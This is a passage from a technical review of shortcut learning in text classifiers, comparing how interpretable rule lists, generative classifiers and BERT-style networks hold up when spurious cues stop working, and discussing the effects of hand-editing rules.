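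Neither experiment tested whether language models write rules that rely on shortcuts in text. Kovács and colleagues say the effect of model bias on the learned rules still needs systematic study. Reading the rules may not be enough to determine that effect, because shortcuts that come from common knowledge look sensible. For example, a reader may be less likely to question a rule that treats links as a sign of spam than an odd rule about the word "rating".

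## Does the accuracy gap remain when the shortcut stops working?

The estimates that interpretable models lose 0 to 17 points of accuracy come from ordinary test sets, where any shortcut in the training data still works. A black box that relies on a shortcut scores higher on these test sets, so part of the measured gap may arise because the interpretable model doesn't use that shortcut.

### Splitting accuracy by whether the cue agrees

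Suppose a website prints an average audience score, either high or low, above every film review, and the score agrees with the reviewer's opinion 90% of the time. A neural network labels 98% of those reviews correctly but only 40% of the others. Someone has edited a rule list to ignore the score, and it gets 88% right in both groups. If q is the share of reviews where the score agrees with the label,

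accuracy = q × (accuracy where the score agrees) + (1 − q) × (accuracy where it conflicts).

The network's accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92.2%, so the list appears to be 4.2 points less accurate. The table shows how overall accuracy changes if the score becomes less reliable while the accuracy within each group stays the same. The last column is for a list whose single rule copies the score.

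| Reviews where the score agrees | Network | Edited list | Score-only list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.2% | 88% | 90% |
| 83% | 88.1% | 88% | 83% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 88% | 50% |
| 10% | 45.8% | 88% | 10% |

The list is readable and also avoids the shortcut, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. A network could ignore the score too. If it did and were right 91% of the time in both groups, only 1.2 of the 4.2 points would come from the shortcut. The other 3 would come from using a readable model, and would remain however unreliable the score became.

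Wang and Culotta deleted suspect words from bag-of-words classifiers and scored the test sentences in two groups. On book reviews, AUC rose by up to 30 points where the deleted words had misled the classifier and fell by about 20 points where they had helped. The classifiers were readable from the start, so readability by itself did not keep them from learning shortcuts.

### Do interpretable models avoid shortcuts by themselves?

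In ordinary tests, the score-only list beats the edited list by two points. It is also as short as a useful list can be, so CORELS would select it. A learner that favours short rules tends to pick strong single cues, whether or not they determine the label.

In *Robust Interpretable Text Classification against Spurious Correlations Using AND-rules with Negation*, Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2022) argue that a different kind of rule can resist shortcuts. They trained classifiers on 1,707 IMDB film reviews, then tested them on 488 others and on versions of those 488 in which paid workers had reversed the opinion with small changes. Unlike the counterfactual edits described earlier, which keep the correct label, these edits reverse it. They leave most other words alone, so an incidental word such as "credits" appears with the opposite label.

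The table gives accuracy in per cent. Most of the figures for the other models come from earlier work by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, who created the edited reviews. ELMo is an older pretrained network.

| Model | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 29.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 27.6 |
| LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 23.6 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 66.7 | 15.2 |
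| Tsetlin machine | 84.3 | 72.1 | 12.2 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 5.2 |

The first two models, simple classifiers that a person can inspect, both fell to about the level of guessing. BERT's lead over the support vector machine grew from 7 points to 31, the opposite of what happened in the invented example. One likely reason is that BERT had already learned from other text that "fascinating" is praise, while a simple classifier has to learn this from the 1,707 reviews. The edits also left some of the original praise or criticism in place, so a low score may reflect difficulty interpreting the edited reviews as well as reliance on shortcuts.

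Among the models without large-scale pretraining, the Tsetlin machine, whose clauses vote on the label, did best. A setting called specificity controls how many words each clause includes. When it is low, most clauses list words that must be absent. For example, a clause might vote "negative" if a review contains none of "friendly", "good" and "like". An incidental word such as "credits" can't trigger a clause like this, so the word has less influence. Accuracy on the edited reviews was 72.1% at a specificity of 2 and 54.3% at 50.

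Several problems weaken this result. Yadav and colleagues chose the specificity setting by its results on the test reviews, which biases the figure upward. They also added related words to each review's features from a resource built on a large body of other text, so the simple classifiers had less information. The machine used 3,000 clauses per label, far too many for anyone to read. Its 20 highest-scoring words for each label still included "8" for positive reviews and "1" for negative ones, which are probably ratings.

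On texts from other sources, the Tsetlin machine was 76.2% accurate on Amazon reviews, 82.5% on Yelp reviews and 65.2% on tweets. That was 0.7 to 4 points better than the support vector machine, but 3 to 14 points worse than BERT.

In Verma's fake-news experiment, by contrast, DistilBERT was slightly more accurate than the linear classifier on familiar subjects but much less accurate on new ones. Whether the gap grows or reverses therefore seems to depend on which cues each model has learned, and a model's readability does not determine that.

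### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Most text classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier learns the probability of the text given each label, multiplies it by how common that label is, and chooses the label with the highest result.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative training makes classifiers less likely to rely on shortcuts. Once a discriminative classifier can label most examples confidently from a shortcut, it learns little else from them. A generative classifier has to model the whole input, so it must also learn the features that determine the label. In their experiments, generative classifiers outperformed discriminative ones under distribution shift on all five benchmarks, but four of the five used images.

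In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They first compared two small networks, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters, on artificial data where a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy than the discriminative one, and irrelevant features harmed it more because it had to model them too. A comparison between two transformers gave the same result.

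Both studies also used the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained from scratch. The networks Kasa and colleagues trained had about 120 million parameters.

| Study | Classifier | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discriminative | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Generative | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Kasa and colleagues | BERT, discriminative | 91.9 | 42.2 |
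| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, generative | 90.0 | 36.7 |
| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, predicts the label after the text | 92.1 | 54.0 |

The two teams selected their models differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Li and colleagues gave equal weight to both labels, whereas Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to the common label, "non-toxic". A classifier that calls more comments toxic has lower average accuracy but does better on toxic comments about a particular group of people, where these classifiers can fail badly.

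A worst-group accuracy of zero doesn't always mean that a model relies on a shortcut. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative network scored zero on its worst group and 88.6% on average. It would get the same scores by labelling every comment non-toxic if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic, so it may have learned nothing.

Another experiment used sentences from film reviews that a language model had rewritten in either youth slang or Shakespearean English. When 90% of the positive training sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for the generative GPT-2. Both networks had learned the shortcut, although the text experiments used only one random seed and the networks differed in more than their training objective.

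Naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, fell to 47.3% accuracy on the edited film reviews when trained on 1,707 reviews. Training it on 19,000 reviews lowered its accuracy further, to 42.8%.

### Seven kinds of shortcut

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of model on shortcuts subtler than a planted nonsense word. In one test, models classified comments as neutral, amused, joyful or excited. The researchers inserted "honestly" into none of the neutral training comments, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it.

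Other shortcuts were synonyms of "honestly", the mention of a country or city, formal or casual language, and the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Two more were in beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for how the beer feels in the mouth. One was a passage about aroma, and the other was the opinion expressed in that passage.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the labels, first with the usual pattern and then with the reversed one. Llama 3 is a language model with eight billion parameters. A2R selects a few sentences and bases its prediction on them, so a person can see the evidence it uses but not how it weighs that evidence.

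| Shortcut | BERT | Llama 3 | A2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 83 → 35 | 71 → 49 | 53 → 38 |
| Synonyms of "honestly" | 83 → 49 | 77 → 57 | 53 → 37 |
| Country or city | 85 → 42 | 78 → 77 | 46 → 45 |
| Formal or casual language | 81 → 31 | 74 → 42 | 51 → 22 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 64 → 19 | 57 → 20 | 39 → 8 |
| Passage about aroma | 79 → 66 | 72 → 70 | 66 → 47 |
| Opinion about aroma | 91 → 69 | 67 → 44 | 78 → 61 |

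BERT's lead over A2R shrank in six of the seven tests, and BERT fell slightly behind in two. With the "honestly" shortcut, BERT went from 30 points ahead to 3 points behind. The gap closed because BERT got much worse, and A2R's score of 38 is still poor. Zhou and colleagues rank models by how much their scores drop, but a model that starts with a low score has less room to fall.

A2R almost completely resisted the country-or-city shortcut, probably because the cue was in a separate sentence that it could leave out. Selecting sentences can't remove a writing style that runs through the whole text, and A2R dropped by about 30 points on both style shortcuts.

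Larger language models did not consistently resist shortcuts better. On restaurant and shop reviews with the "honestly" shortcut, the score of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell from 72 to 16, while that of the 7-billion version fell only from 51 to 47. In more recent tests, Matton and colleagues also found severe failures in models with up to 12 billion parameters. No published test of this kind appears to cover the strongest current models. A model that classifies texts from instructions alone can't learn a shortcut from the analyst's training data, but it may have shortcuts of its own, such as agreeing with any opinion stated in the text.

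### Deleting a rule by hand

A person who finds a shortcut in a readable model can remove it directly. Deleting the score rule from the earlier three-line list raises the number of errors on the 1,000 film reviews from 110 to 174, which lowers accuracy by 6.4 points. All the extra errors are on the 200 high-score reviews, where errors rise from 10 to 74.

The deletion improves accuracy only if the score becomes much less reliable. In the original data, 5% of high-score reviews are negative. If that share rose to 32%, and praise words stayed as common as before among positive reviews and among negative ones, the two lists would make the same number of errors. At 50%, the original list would get 100 of the 200 high-score reviews wrong, and the edited list about 58.

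Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, measured this trade-off on comments about 17 identities, such as "gay" and "black". They trained a logistic regression on word frequencies to detect toxic comments, then trained another with the identity words replaced by a placeholder. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. They also measured how often each model was right about a comment no matter which identity word it contained. The first model scored only 74.9%, while the second stayed at 89.0% because it ignored those words.

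The average loss was 1.1 points, but accuracy on comments containing "gay" changed much more, rising by 19 points on non-toxic comments and falling by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of the loss was unavoidable, since a comment can be toxic about one group and harmless about another. The labels were also biased. For example, a comment that only said a user was gay was labeled toxic.

Deleting a cue can reduce accuracy even if the cue adds no information. Khani and Liang show this with a small linear model, adapted here to film reviews. Suppose two phrases each add 2 to a review's true positivity, while a printed score rises by 1 with the first phrase and by 1.5 with the second. The only training review contains just the first phrase.

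- Without the score, the learner gives the first phrase a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.
- With the score, it can fit the same review using smaller weights, 1 for the first phrase and 1 for the score.

For a new review with only the second phrase, the model with the score predicts 1.5 and the model without it predicts 0. The correct answer is 2. The score helped because it carried information about a phrase missing from the training data. If the score had fallen with the second phrase, using it would have made the prediction worse. In an experiment with images, the difference between the two kinds of model shrank as the training data grew.

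### When another feature takes its place

Deleting a rule from a rule list without retraining doesn't create new rules, but texts that matched the deleted rule now move down the list, where a related rule, such as one about the word "rating", may match them. If the list is retrained, it may also learn new rules that replace the deleted one. In another of Khani and Liang's linear examples, removing one of two misleading cues raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

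*Bias in Bios* (2019) tests classifiers that identify people's occupations from online biographies. When the researchers deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" and retrained the classifiers, overall accuracy hardly changed. The gaps in accuracy between men and women shrank but remained large for some occupations. The neural network gave more weight to the word "women" than before.

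A separate classifier could still predict a person's gender from the edited biographies with 65.5% accuracy using word counts, or 68.2% using a neural network, in a sample where guessing would give 50%. Deleting every word that correlated with gender would not have been feasible because there were so many.

### What people achieve by editing rules

*HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) tested hand-edited rules for finding contract sentences about communication between the parties, using documents from a different source. Deep learning had produced 188 weighted rules from 28,174 sentences in IBM's procurement contracts. Four IBM data scientists each spent about 30 minutes choosing and changing rules, and kept five to eight. The test set contained 1,259 sentences from contracts outside IBM.

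| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 188 weighted rules, unedited | 0.67 |
| Rules from all four people combined | 0.55 |
| LSTM | 0.44 |
| Best individual rules, chosen automatically | 0.41 |
| Rules from one person, on average | 0.32 |

The unedited rules did best, and a typical person working alone did worse than automatic selection, though Yang and colleagues emphasise that the combined rules beat the LSTM. The participants were trying to build a small, readable set of rules, not to remove a known shortcut, so the experiment mostly measures how much accuracy is lost by shortening a model. Nobody appears to have planted a shortcut in text, asked people to remove it from a rule list, and measured accuracy with and without the shortcut.

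*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) gives a clearer example of a useful edit, although it concerns patient records, not text. A readable model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it, possibly because hospitals treated them sooner and more intensively. Using this prediction to decide who needs less care would be dangerous, so the researchers, who included a physician, removed the effect of asthma from the model.

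Test data from the same hospitals would reflect the same treatment, so this edit could lower the model's measured accuracy even if it corrects a real error. *Co-creating a globally interpretable model with human input* (2023) notes more generally that when people add knowledge about conditions missing from the training data, the test data may lack those conditions too. Judging an edit therefore requires texts in which the cue conflicts with the label.

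A language model can also do the editing. In *MoRE-LLM* (2025), which uses tabular data, the model rewrites or removes learned rules that contradict its knowledge of the subject, but it might keep shortcuts that look sensible.

### Repairing the black box too

People can also repair black boxes, so an edited rule list should be compared with a repaired network. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, studied invariant risk minimisation, which trains a model on several sources of text and penalises it for using relationships that change between sources. The method rejected planted shortcuts, even when some labels were wrong. Actor names in film reviews were harder to reject, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the penalty carefully. The method would miss a shortcut that works equally well in every source, just as separate certificates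 do.

Repairing a classifier doesn't necessarily reduce its ordinary accuracy much. One method Ravuru and Srivastava tested lowered BERT's accuracy on sentence pairs by about one point, although it left much of the shortcut in place. CLIPPER's estimated accuracy loss on sentiment was 11 to 17 points. The tasks differ, but if repairing a sentiment classifier reduced its accuracy by a similarly small amount, most of that gap would remain after the repair.
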